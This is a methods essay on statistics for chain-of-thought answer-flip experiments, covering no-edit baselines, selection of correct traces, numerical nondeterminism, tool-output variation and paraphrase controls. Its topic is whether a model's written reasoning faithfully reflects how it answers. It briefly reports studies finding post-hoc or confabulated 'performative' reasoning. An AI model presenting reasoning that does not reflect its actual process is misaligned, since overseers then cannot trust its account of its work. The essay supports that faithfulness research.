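# Sampling noise and statistical power in answer-flip rates from chain-of-thought interventions

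## How an answer-flip experiment works

An answer-flip experiment tests whether some part of a language model's written reasoning affects its answer. The experimenter takes a text in which a model reasons to an answer, changes one part, lets the model continue from the changed text, and checks whether the final answer changes. The share of answers that change is the flip rate. Researchers use it to judge how far they can trust written reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer. But the same model, given the same text twice, often produces two different answers, so some of the flips would have happened even if the text had not been changed.

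### Traces and tools

Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text a model writes to work through a problem before answering is called its chain of thought. Many models also use tools while they work. *ToRL* (2025) describes tool-integrated reasoning, in which the model writes code, an interpreter runs it, and the model continues reasoning from the output. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes this as a loop. At each turn the model writes either prose or code. If it writes code, a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) runs it and returns printed output or an error message, which is added to the history for the next turn. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or runs out of turns. The trace is the full record of the model's prose, its code and the tool outputs.

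*R1-Code-Interpreter* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical example of a model checking its own answer, on a task that involves rearranging stacks of blocks. The model's first script times out after 60 seconds, a second script with a better search method finds a list of moves, and a third replays the moves and prints "Correct" before the model answers. Chen and colleagues report that the share of traces with such self-checks rose substantially during reinforcement learning, although the reward covered only correct answers, format and a limit on the number of turns. In the block example, the model had the list of moves before the check ran and gave the same list as its answer afterwards, so the rise in self-checks may not mean that they improve its answers.

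In a similar hypothetical case, a model writes a solution to a counting problem, runs a short script that tests it on a few small cases, gets output showing that they all pass, and answers. Did the check affect the answer?

### One prefix, many answers

At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software draws one at random. Two settings affect the draw. Temperature divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most likely token. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1 have probabilities of about 91% and 9% at temperature 0.6. Top-p restricts the draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. In *Thought Anchors*, a study of which sentences in a trace matter, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p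 0.95. Their traces averaged 4,208 tokens, so there were many points at which a less likely token could be drawn and change the text that followed.

Now cut a trace at some position and keep everything before the cut, question included. This prefix does not determine a final answer. It determines a probability for each possible answer *a*:

P(*a* | prefix) = the sum of P(*c* | prefix) over every continuation *c* that ends in *a*.

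There are too many possible continuations to list, so researchers estimate the distribution of answers by sampling. They hold the prefix fixed, generate a continuation through to its final answer, note the answer, and repeat. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is therefore not enough to support a causal claim. The recorded answer, the one at the end of the original trace, is itself one sample.

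The answer distribution also changes as the text grows, sometimes abruptly. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, mapped it token by token for GPT-3.5, now an old model. On one trivia question, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the 34th token of the response, where the distribution collapsed onto a wrong name, Mia Sara. Restarting the model a few tokens before that point would give very different results from restarting it a few tokens after, even though the trace is the same.

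### Edits and plain resampling

The method goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, paraphrased it or replaced it with rows of dots, then checked whether the answers changed. Lanham and colleagues wanted to know whether the reasoning was post-hoc, meaning that the model produced it after reaching its conclusion. They reasoned that if an inserted mistake changes the answer, the model is probably not ignoring its reasoning, and if answers rarely change, the reasoning probably has little effect on them.

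The common edits look like this when someone applies them to the invented trace:

| Edit | What the experimenter does | In the checking-script trace |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate | Cuts the trace and asks for the answer at once | Stops after the solution and requests the answer |
| Delete | Removes a step, then lets the model continue | Takes out the script and its output |
| Paraphrase | Rewords a passage and keeps its meaning | Restates the solution in other words |
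| Insert an error | Plants a wrong step or a false fact | Alters a number in the solution |
| Replace a step | Swaps a step for different text | Puts another script's output where the real one stood |

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, offer a fuller catalogue of seven edits. Two are benign (a paraphrase, and a step that another model completes), two add noise (random characters, or a paragraph of Wikipedia), and three try to mislead (a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact, the opening of an unrelated train of thought). They apply each at five positions, from a tenth to nine tenths of the way through the trace.

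Unlike all of these, plain resampling keeps the prefix unchanged and draws a new continuation. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) did this at the 25th and the 200th token of a small reasoning model's answers to exam questions and found that accuracy fell sharply. If the original answers and the new continuations come from the same model at the same settings, resampling should flip individual answers in both directions but leave average accuracy unchanged. Sampling noise alone can't produce a large drop, so the result points to some other difference, perhaps in the decoding settings or in how the experimenters picked the originals.

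Deletion is similar to resampling. If the script and its output come last in the prefix, deleting them leaves exactly the text that an experimenter would get by backing up one step and resampling from there. Bogdan and colleagues base their measure on this, comparing continuations that keep a sentence with continuations that start just before it. The deletion becomes a test of the check when the experimenter compares the resulting continuations with ones that keep the check.

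Deleting the script removes it only at that position. The model can write it again later, and Macar and colleagues found that removed ideas often do resurface. In a sandbox like the one in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, variables also persist from one call to the next, so anything the script left in memory remains unless the experimenter resets the sandbox as well.

### What people infer from a flip

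Answer-flip experiments edit the trace because counting how often tool-using traces end in correct answers "cannot separate 'tool helped' from 'tool happened to coincide with a correct answer'" (*With Tools or Because of Tools?*, 2026). Watching the answer as the trace unfolds has a related problem. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tracked the probability of the committed answer through 1,704 apparent reasoning steps that it had already flagged as confabulated, across 314 traces. The committed answer never changed during any of these steps, and the paper concludes that the model was filling space rather than checking. That may be right, but a real check that passes also leaves the answer unchanged. To learn whether a check mattered, an experimenter has to remove it or change what it returned.

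Lanham and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly school-level science questions. They took the high figure to mean that the model relied on its reasoning and the low ones to mean that it mostly had its answer already.

Neither inference is safe on its own. An unchanged answer can mean that the model ignored the edit or that it repaired the damage. The models that von Recum and colleagues tested usually recovered, often after writing "Wait" and reconsidering for a sentence or two. Every model in the study had solved these problems beforehand, which favours recovery. A model that rejects an inserted false fact is using the text, but its unchanged answer counts as no flip. The paraphrase, which was supposed to be harmless, lowered accuracy most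 consistently. It removed expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style.

A changed answer is also ambiguous. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, studied models that zoom in on parts of an image before answering. One test replaced every returned crop with a crop from elsewhere in the same picture. On V\*, a benchmark of fine visual detail, DeepEyes's accuracy went from 83.3% to 83.8%, which suggests that the crops contributed almost nothing. Mini-o3's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 23.6%, but not all of this drop can be read as dependence on the crops. In 84.8% of the corrupted runs, the model hit the limit on tool calls because it kept calling the tool for the crop it had not received. When Wang and colleagues forced an answer at the limit, accuracy partly recovered but stayed well below normal.

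They also ran a narrower test, which swaps one crop, keeps the text before it fixed, and reads the model's probabilities for the answer options directly. This avoids the randomness of sampling a continuation, but it measures only how the model would answer immediately, without the text it would otherwise have written first.

### The counts, and the words for their uncertainty

In the checking-script example, suppose the experimenter cuts the trace just after the script's output and samples 100 continuations without editing the remaining text. Then she deletes the script and its output and samples 100 more. The example and its numbers are invented for illustration.

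| | Recorded answer | Another answer | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Script and output deleted | 66 | 34 | 34% |

Deleting the check flipped 34% of answers, but 20% flip with no edit (the no-edit flip rate). The effect of the deletion is the difference, an excess flip rate of 14 percentage points. This baseline is easy to leave out. Lanham and colleagues sampled their traces at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95, and after planting a mistake they sampled the rest of the reasoning afresh, but their main text describes no matching rerun with the original sentence left in place.

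The 14 points are an estimate, since another 200 continuations would give somewhat different counts. The standard error is the typical distance between a rate measured on a sample of this size and the true rate. For a share *p* out of *n* independent continuations, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 4.0 points for the 20% rate and 4.7 points for the 34% rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that captures the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the experiment. It extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the measured rate, which gives about 12% to 28% for the no-edit rate.

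The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the edit had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Power is the probability that the test gives a significant result when the edit has an effect of a stated size, and the usual target is 80%.

In an ordinary benchmark comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points to reach p < 0.05 if the analyst treats their scores as independent (Sida Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). A true difference of exactly 11 points would reach significance only about half the time, a power of around 50%.

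He also separates two kinds of noise that a single error bar tends to blur. Some variation comes from the model's random draw on a given question, and some from which questions happened to be in the test. The two add up:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

Noise from the choice of questions remains even when the model is deterministic. If one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, the second is not reliably better, because a different set of 100 questions would typically shift either score by about five points.

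Flip experiments have both kinds of noise and add a third. Continuations vary from draw to draw, as the 20 flips without an edit show. Problems also vary, since nearly all continuations may agree on one question and split evenly on another. The third source of noise is the position of the edit. Von Recum and colleagues found that early edits did more damage than late ones, and the average trace of Bogdan and colleagues has 144 sentences to choose from. In the checking-script example, all 200 continuations come from one trace, on one problem, at one position, so the standard errors of 4.0 and 4.7 points cover only the variation between draws. Ten thousand more continuations from the same two prefixes would shrink these errors almost to zero, but whether deleting a check would matter on another problem would remain just as uncertain.

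## Measuring how often answers change with no edit

In the checking-script example, the no-edit flip rate of 20% is the share of continuations whose answer differs from the recorded answer. Comparing the continuations with each other would have given a different rate.

### Two flip rates from one distribution

Write p(*a*) for the probability that a continuation from the chosen position ends in answer *a*. If the experimenter compares each continuation with a fixed recorded answer *a*, then

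no-edit flip rate against a recorded answer = 1 − p(*a*).

If she compares two fresh continuations with each other, both end in *a* with probability p(*a*) × p(*a*), because the draws are independent. Adding this up over every possible answer gives the chance that they agree, so

no-edit flip rate between two independent draws = 1 − Σ p(*a*)².

If a model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and the recorded answer is the more common one, a new sample will differ from it 20% of the time. Two independent new samples will differ from each other with probability 1 − (0.64 + 0.04), or 32%.

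The rate at which reruns differ from the recorded answer is closely related to the rate at which two independent draws differ, because the recorded answer is itself a draw. From this prefix, 80% of original runs would have recorded the common answer, and 20% of their reruns flip. The other 20% would have recorded the rare answer, and 80% of their reruns flip. The average flip rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. A study of one trace can therefore get a no-edit rate of 20% or 80% from the same prefix, depending on which answer the original run reached, while an average over many unselected traces tends towards the rate for two independent draws.

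To estimate the second rate from a sample, count the pairs of continuations that disagree. If 80 continuations give one answer and 20 give another, 1,600 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, or 32.3%. Putting the observed shares into 1 − Σp² underestimates the rate, giving on average (*n* − 1)/*n* times the true value. The difference is negligible with 100 continuations, but with eight, a true rate of 32% is estimated as 28% on average.

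Both formulas count any change of answer as a flip, including a change from one wrong answer to another, which leaves the score the same. If the 20% in the example splits evenly between two wrong answers, the flip rate between independent draws rises from 32% to 34%, but accuracy stays the same.

### Running the control

The control has to match the edited arm in everything except the edit. The experimenter restarts the model from the same position in the same trace, with the same temperature, top-p, system prompt and tools. If she can, she passes the model the original tokens rather than text, because retokenizing text sometimes splits words differently.

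The length limit is easy to get wrong. If the original run had a limit of 8,000 tokens and is cut at token 6,000, a continuation with a fresh allowance of 8,000 can finish reasoning that the original run had no room for, and its answer may differ for that reason alone. Some continuations will reach the limit without answering. These can be counted as flips or not, but the rule has to be the same in both arms, because an edit can change how often the model runs out of tokens, as the swapped image crops did for Mini-o3.

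The edited and unedited runs also have to use the same program to extract the final answer, and it has to treat "0.5" and "1/2" as one answer. Otherwise a change of format counts as a flip. With a hosted model, alternating edited and unedited requests is safer than running the two arms weeks apart, since the provider may change the model or its servers in between.

The experimenter also has to repeat the control at every position they edit. As a trace grows, p(*a*) rises in some traces and falls in others, but its average over all the traces the model might write stays the same. This spreading raises the average of p(*a*)², so the flip rate between independent draws falls, on average, as the cut moves later, and reaches zero once the answer has been written. Suppose p starts at 0.8, and halfway through it has risen to 0.95 in half of the traces and dropped to 0.65 in the rest. The flip rate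 is then 9.5% in the first group and 45.5% in the second, for an average of 27.5%, compared with 32% at the start.

A raw comparison of early and late edits will therefore tend to show more flips for the early ones even if the edits have no effect. This may explain some of the extra damage that von Recum and colleagues saw from early edits, although an early mistake also has more text to spread through.

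### How large the rate is in practice

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, ran what amounts to a large no-edit control while looking for a sign that an answer is correct, which they could use to weight answers in a vote among many samples. They cut each trace after 75% of its tokens, had the model complete it again, and checked whether it reached the same answer. They did this for five reasoning models on one set of science problems and three of competition mathematics. The table gives their results as flip rates, with the range across the five models.

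| Benchmark | No-edit flips, first answer correct | No-edit flips, first answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 34.0–55.0% | 62.5–86.0% |
| HMMT February 2026 | 12.2–25.5% | 50.4–70.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 4.5–30.5% | 38.3–73.9% |
| Brumo 2025 | 16.2–24.4% | 43.3–84.7% |

These rates are high for reruns that keep three quarters of the reasoning. They cover only problems that a model answered both correctly and incorrectly in its first batch of samples (128 per problem for most models). The rate over a whole benchmark would usually be lower, because it would include questions that the model always gets right. But an edit also has the most room to change the answer on problems with mixed answers.

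With no edit, wrong answers recurred less often than correct ones for every model on every benchmark. One likely reason is that a problem has one correct answer and many wrong ones, so the probability of being wrong is divided among many answers. A researcher who deletes a step from both correct and wrong traces will probably see more flips in the wrong ones, but can't conclude anything from that before subtracting each group's own no-edit flip rate.

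Temperature also affects the rate. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, put 187 questions about causation and 250 about logical validity to the older models GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, in independent sessions at a range of temperatures. The share of answers that differed between sessions generally rose with temperature, but average accuracy barely changed, at least up to temperature 1. A stable benchmark score is therefore not evidence that individual answers are stable, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others.

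They also asked the models, within a session, to think again carefully. At temperature 0, GPT-4 Turbo then changed 61% of its answers on the causal questions, whereas independent runs at that temperature differed on about 1% of questions. The request to reconsider is an intervention, so the 61% belongs with the flip rates measured after edits, and almost all of it is in excess of the no-edit rate.

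### Traces kept because they were correct

Researchers often edit only traces that ended in the right answer. An error after the edit may still come from sampling noise, because one correct run shows only that p, the probability of a correct answer with no edit, is above zero.

Suppose the model solves half the problems in a set every time (p = 1) and the other half 70% of the time (p = 0.7). The experimenter runs each problem once and keeps the ones the model solved. She keeps all of the first half and 70% of the second, so the less reliable problems make up 0.35/0.85, or 41%, of the kept set. When she reruns the kept problems with nothing changed, the model gets 30% of that 41% wrong, which is about 12% of all reruns. Accuracy was 100% on the original runs because she kept only solved problems, and it falls to about 88% on the reruns.

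In general, the chance that a kept problem comes out correct again is

mean of p² ÷ mean of p,

where both means run over the problems before the selection. For a cut partway through the trace, p is the probability at the cut. The ratio equals 1 only if every problem that the model ever solves is one that it always solves. The column for correct first answers in the table above is a direct measurement of this effect. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, between 34% and 55% of the correct answers failed to recur, depending on the model.

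von Recum and colleagues selected their mathematics problems in this way. They kept 600 that all nine of their models had answered correctly and wrote that, as a result, "observed errors arise only from interventions". That is too strong, although their filter was much stricter than the one in the example. If all nine models had the same p on each problem, a problem with p = 0.7 would survive nine runs only 4% of the time, and the no-edit flip rate in the example would drop from 12% to about 1%. If the models found different problems hard, the eight other results would say little about the ninth model, and the rate would stay closer to 12%.

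Their main measure is also less sensitive to chance errors, which is partly why they chose it. It counts a model as robust on a problem when at least five of eight continuations are correct. At p = 0.7, eight unedited continuations still include fewer than five correct answers 19% of the time. Across the kept problems in the example, the failure rate with no edit would be 8% under this measure, against 12% for single continuations. Under their strictest measure, which requires all eight to be correct, a problem with p = 0.7 would fail 94% of the time. Noise of this kind only lowers the scores, so it doesn't threaten their finding that the models usually recover. It matters more for the small differences between one edit and another.

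One test in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a simpler filter, keeping only correct generations. For each pair of model and dataset, it takes 50 of these, replaces the reasoning with an ellipsis, and counts how often the answer changes. If the original generations were random draws, the formula applies to them directly.

The experimenter can easily fix this and still select correct traces, as long as she draws fresh unedited continuations from them and leaves the original run out of the count. That run is correct by definition, so including it would lower the no-edit flip rate. Both arms then come from the same selected traces, so she can fairly subtract the no-edit rate from the edited rate. The result applies only to problems the model can solve, which may be the ones she cares about.

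### Temperature zero and fixed seeds

In principle, either of two settings should remove the sampling noise and make an unedited rerun identical to the original. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most likely token. At higher temperatures, the software can use a fixed seed so that its random number generator produces the same numbers every time.

In practice, setting the temperature to 0 usually doesn't stop answers from changing. Pawitan and Holmes found that 1% of answers changed at temperature 0. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) reports larger figures for models that judge other models' answers. Going from temperature 1 to temperature 0 cut the share of flipped verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still gave inconsistent verdicts on 7 of 29 questions, with a flip rate of 50% on one of them. Verdicts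 differ from answers at the end of a long trace, but these results show that the remaining noise can vary widely across models and questions.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the cause to rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because 0.1 + 10²⁰ rounds to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token.

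The order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling, because it processes them in batches. When a batch is large, each processor core computes a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds the partial results at the end. The same request can therefore get slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. The post argues that text generation is not affected by the unpredictable order in which parallel cores finish, which is the usual explanation for the differences. The server computes exactly the same result if it receives exactly the same batch, but a user can't control who else is sending requests.

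Most of these tiny differences change nothing, but at temperature 0 they can reverse which of two nearly tied tokens is ahead. They can also change which token is picked when the seed is fixed. Suppose that the random number is 0.8 and that the software picks token A whenever this number is below A's probability. It then picks A if A's probability is 80.01%, but not if it is 79.99%. After that, the two runs continue from different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. Besides batch size, it lists the number and version of the processors as causes.

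Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". These are differences in wording, most of which would not change a final answer. When the lab replaced the routines that depend on batch size with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of load, all 1,000 texts were identical. On a smaller model, a test job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode built on this work in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

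With batch-invariant routines and temperature 0, the no-edit flip rate is exactly zero, which makes it a poor baseline. The model still encounters near-ties between possible next tokens, and any change to the text can alter which one it picks, even an edit that rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. If we subtract a baseline of zero, we attribute every such flip to the content of the edit. The result still depends on chance, because the experiment covers only one of the paths the model could have taken.

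### The replica floor

Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how much of this numerical noise reaches the results of an experiment very similar to an answer-flip study. The experiment tests which single tokens determine whether a model gets a problem right. It cuts a trace at a token, then continues it several times with that token and several times with the runner-up in its place. The token's credit is the difference between the shares of correct answers in the two sets.

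Studies of this kind usually restart the model by feeding it the text up to the cut as a new prompt. This doesn't exactly restore the state the model was in when it first wrote the next token. During generation, the software stores intermediate results for every token processed (the KV cache). Feeding the text back in recomputes those results in different chunks and batches, with slightly different rounding.

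Matteson sampled eight traces per problem at temperature 0.7 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and picked tokens where the runner-up was at least 37% as likely as the top choice. He then ran every continuation three times with identical seeds. The first pass resumed from the stored state, and the second resubmitted the same batch from that state. The third cleared the store and fed the text back in. For each pass, he recorded whether a token's credit was positive, negative or zero, and counted how often this differed from the first pass. The disagreement between the first two passes is the replica floor.

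| Configuration | Replica floor | Prefix fed back in | Added by re-feeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 4 continuations per option | 15.1% | 33.8% | 18.7 points |
| Same model, 8 continuations | 10.4% | 35.7% | 25.3 points |
| Same model, 16 continuations | 23.0% | 36.8% | 13.8 points |
| Same model, 1 continuation at temperature 0 | 13.8% | 40.2% | 26.5 points |
| A Qwen 7B model after reinforcement learning, 4 continuations | 9.1% | 35.4% | 26.3 points |
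| Phi-4-mini, 4 continuations | 20.8% | 48.6% | 27.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 4 continuations, batch-invariant | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Two identical batches with identical seeds, sent seconds apart, disagreed on 9% to 23% of the estimates, and feeding the prefix back in added another 14 to 28 percentage points. In the last row, which used batch-invariant routines, all three passes matched exactly on all 395 tokens, so the disagreement in that configuration without those routines came from the arithmetic, not from a fault in the experiment.

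The rate at which individual answers changed was probably much lower than these percentages, which are not flip rates. With four continuations per option, credit moves in steps of a quarter, so one changed answer can take it from zero to positive. Most of the disagreements were of this kind. Reversals between positive and negative credit made up at most 6.2% of the estimates in any configuration. The percentages also exclude tokens whose credit was zero in all three passes, which were nearly three quarters of the tokens in the batch-invariant run. This exclusion favours the headline result somewhat, because a token can be counted solely because re-feeding gave it a non-zero credit. When Matteson restricted the count to tokens with non-zero credit in the first pass, re-feeding still added 7 to 21 points, well beyond chance in a test that allows for several tokens coming from the same problem.

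The noise had no clear direction. In the main configuration, re-feeding shifted the average credit by −0.011, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.029 to 0.006. An average over many positions is therefore fairly reliable, but the noise can change which positions are listed as most important. Matteson selected the tokens whose credit was at least 0.5 in either direction and measured the overlap between passes as the number of tokens selected in both, divided by the number selected in either. The overlap was between 0.63 and 0.96 for the two passes from the stored state, and between 0.34 and 0.90 for the first pass and the re-fed one.

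The study covers only one set of easy problems, three models of modest size and one version of the software, and it examines only tokens where the model's top choices were nearly tied. Matteson also develops a tool for saving and restoring model states, which gives him an interest in the result, although the remedy he prefers is batch-invariant software that others built. The most important limitation for answer-flip experiments is that he ran the re-fed pass only once. Experimenters who edit a trace normally feed both the edited and unedited text back in, so the noise in their comparison is the disagreement between two re-fed runs, which could be larger or smaller than the figures in the table.

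How much numerical noise matters depends on the experiment's design. If a researcher samples at an ordinary temperature with fresh seeds in both arms, numerical noise adds a little to randomness that is already large, and the no-edit control measures the two together. Numerical noise becomes a problem when the design relies on removing sampling randomness, either by using temperature 0 or by sharing random numbers between the arms. In that case, the researcher should run the same batch twice and report how often the answers disagree.

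### Tools that return something different

In a tool-use trace, the tools' outputs can vary as well as the model's. The text before the cut contains the original tool outputs word for word, but every call after the cut runs live and may return something different.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, measured how often results change with no edit, without using a model. They train software agents by returning to a decision in a coding task, trying another action and comparing the outcomes, which works only if the environment behaves the same way each time. To check this, they ran the tests on each candidate task's reference solution three times in separate sandboxes. Results differed between runs in 6.8% of the tasks from one collection and 9.4% from another, although the code was the same. Typical causes were tests that depended on the order in which Python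 lists the members of a set, on randomised hashes, or on the local time zone.

They changed the random seeds and shuffled the order of the tests between runs, so a replay that holds these fixed should do better. But three runs are a weak check, because a task whose tests fail one time in ten still gives three identical results, and so passes, 73% of the time.

Li and colleagues also report the combined effect of model and tool noise. They evaluated two untrained agents three times each at temperature 0, and the scores had a standard deviation of 1.4 to 1.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, 1.4 points is seven tasks. More tasks than that may have changed outcome, because a task that newly passes offsets one that newly fails in the score.

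In the checking-script example, a script that tests fixed small cases will print the same thing every time, but one that picks its cases at random, prints its running time or downloads a package may not. The experimenter can save the state of the sandbox at the cut and start every continuation in both arms from that copy, with the clock and the random seeds fixed. For tasks that use the network, Li and colleagues also froze every software package at one version, recorded the replies to web requests and replayed them when a request was repeated.

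Recorded replies suit an answer-flip experiment less well, because a continuation from an edited trace is more likely to make a request that nobody recorded. Li and colleagues exclude a task when a request has no match. Applying that rule to individual continuations would remove more from the edited arm than from the unedited one, and would tend to remove those in which the edit had changed what the model did.

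## Choosing the control for an edit

In the checking-script example, deleting the script raised the flip rate from 20% to 34%. Sampling noise alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large, but the deletion removed a test result, shortened the text, and left the model to continue from a sentence of prose instead of a tool's output. Unedited reruns can't separate the effects of these three changes because they include none of them.

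An experimenter who deletes a reasoning step can compare the resulting flip rate with three controls. Unedited reruns show whether the deletion flips more answers than sampling alone does. A harmless edit of the same size, such as a paraphrase, shows whether the deletion flips more answers than any rewording would. An unrelated edit in the same part of the trace, such as deleting a different step of equal length, shows whether the deleted step matters more than its neighbours.

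The first two are connected. Write f for the flip rate under each condition:

f(edit) − f(no edit) = [f(edit) − f(harmless)] + [f(harmless) − f(no edit)].

The left side is the excess flip rate. The first bracket on the right is what the edit adds to the effect of rewording, and the second is the effect of rewording alone. The harmless edit's flip rate already includes sampling noise, so the first bracket needs no further correction. The experimenter still needs the unedited reruns to calculate the second bracket, which is the only check on whether the harmless edit was harmless.

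### How much rewording alone can do

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured how often rewording a prompt changes a model's answer, as a control for more specific edits. They swapped every gendered word in 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, leaving out questions where the patient's gender matters clinically. For the control, they had GPT-5.2 reword one randomly chosen sentence in each question, changing about as many tokens as the gender swap had. A DeepSeek reasoning model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions after the gender swap and 14.1% after the rewording (p = 0.27 for the difference). Without the control, the 14.9% would have looked like gender bias.

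The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, flipped its answer on 7.4% of questions after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase (p = 0.038). This is some evidence that gender affects answers in this model, but rewording alone would account for about four fifths of the flips after the gender swap.

Yang and colleagues explain this by noting that any edit that changes a fact in a text also changes its words. A gender swap changes both the patient's gender and specific tokens, and the model may be responding to either.

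Yang and colleagues then returned to MedPerturb, a set of 100 clinical cases. The MedPerturb paper had concluded that models are sensitive to a patient's gender and style of writing. For each case, two Llama models answered yes or no to whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed resources such as lab tests. The edits swapped gender, removed it, added uncertain language ("maybe", "I think"), or added colourful language. Four edits, three questions and two models make 24 comparisons. Yang and colleagues scored each with five measures, for a total of 120 tests against a size-matched paraphrase. After they lowered the significance threshold to allow for the number of tests, five results remained significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model. These five results come from only two of the 24 comparisons, because the five measures describe the same model's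 responses to the same cases.

In an appendix, they ran the weaker comparison, with repeated sampling of the unchanged prompt as the control. They drew ten answers per prompt at temperature 0.7 and tested whether answers to the edited and original prompts differed by more than sampling noise. The difference exceeded noise in 14 of the 24 comparisons, including all 12 with uncertain or colourful language and two gender swaps on the larger model. Twelve of the 14 did not exceed the paraphrase control on any measure.

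Some of the 12 effects that disappeared in the paraphrase test may have been more than rewording. The two analyses use different statistics, one based on ten sampled answers and the other on next-token probabilities or a majority vote of three. The paraphrase test is also stricter, because the edit must move the answers further than the paraphrase does on average, whereas the sampling test counts any difference. Yang and colleagues acknowledge these differences but don't estimate how much of the drop from 14 effects to two each one explains. With 100 cases, the test could also easily miss a modest effect. For example, uncertain language on the larger model reached p = 0.016 on one measure but missed the corrected threshold of about 0.004.

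Some edits can pass the paraphrase control. To check this, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked the model whether the patient was male. The smaller model's answer flipped in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase. Someone editing traces could include a similar check, such as changing the final number just before the model states its answer. If that doesn't flip more answers than the control does, something is wrong with the experiment.

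### What to match

A paraphrase is a fair control only if it changes about as much text as the edit it is compared with. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of paraphrased tokens from 5% to 60%, the smaller Llama model's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on the question about managing at home and from 5% to 13% on the question about a visit. The rate stayed flat on the third question, where the model answered yes in 99 of the 100 original cases, which left little room for change.

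The result can therefore depend on the choice of control. On the question about managing at home, the flip rate for colourful language was 26 points higher than for one irrelevant sentence added at the start of the prompt, and 17 points higher than for a paraphrase of similar size.

The size of an edit was measured as the number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the original. GPT-5.2 had up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase within half a percentage point of the target size. It succeeded 153 times out of 157 for targets of up to 5%, but only 43 times out of 196 for targets above 20%. Every paraphrase that missed its target changed too little of the text. A control that changes too little makes the real edit look stronger, so the mismatch can't explain the many null results, but it may have contributed to the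 few positive ones. The shortfall was small for most of the colourful edits.

The control for a deletion needs to match the change in length as well as the number of tokens changed. Deleting a 150-token script and rewording 150 tokens both change 150 tokens, but only the deletion shortens the text. Du (2026), in *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?*, used length-matched controls for edits to the documents that a system retrieves to answer a question. Du added missing evidence or removed unhelpful passages, and compared each edit with a sham edit of the same length and position. Adding evidence corrected 22.3 percentage points more of the failed answers than its sham did, and removing unhelpful passages corrected 10.1 points more, so neither effect came only from the change in prompt length.

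The edit and its control should also match on whether they alter a statement of the answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave a small Qwen model worked solutions to 300 school-level word problems and corrupted the last third of each solution. Accuracy fell by 76 points. When Garcia removed the closing line that stated the answer before corrupting the last third of what remained, accuracy fell by 4 points. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer. Larger models did this much less, and the effect was close to zero at 32 billion parameters. The solutions also came from the dataset, not from the model itself. Even so, if a deleted step contains "so the answer is 42" and the control step doesn't, the comparison may be very weak evidence about reasoning.

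### Controls inside a trace

Yang and colleagues edited prompts, so applying their result to edits inside a trace is an inference. It is plausible because the model conditions on its own earlier text in the same way as on a prompt. But traces repeat themselves, so rewording one step may matter less than rewording a sentence in a short medical case. A model that continues from the middle of a trace may also write thousands of tokens before it answers, which gives it more chances to recover from the edit and adds sampling noise to every arm.

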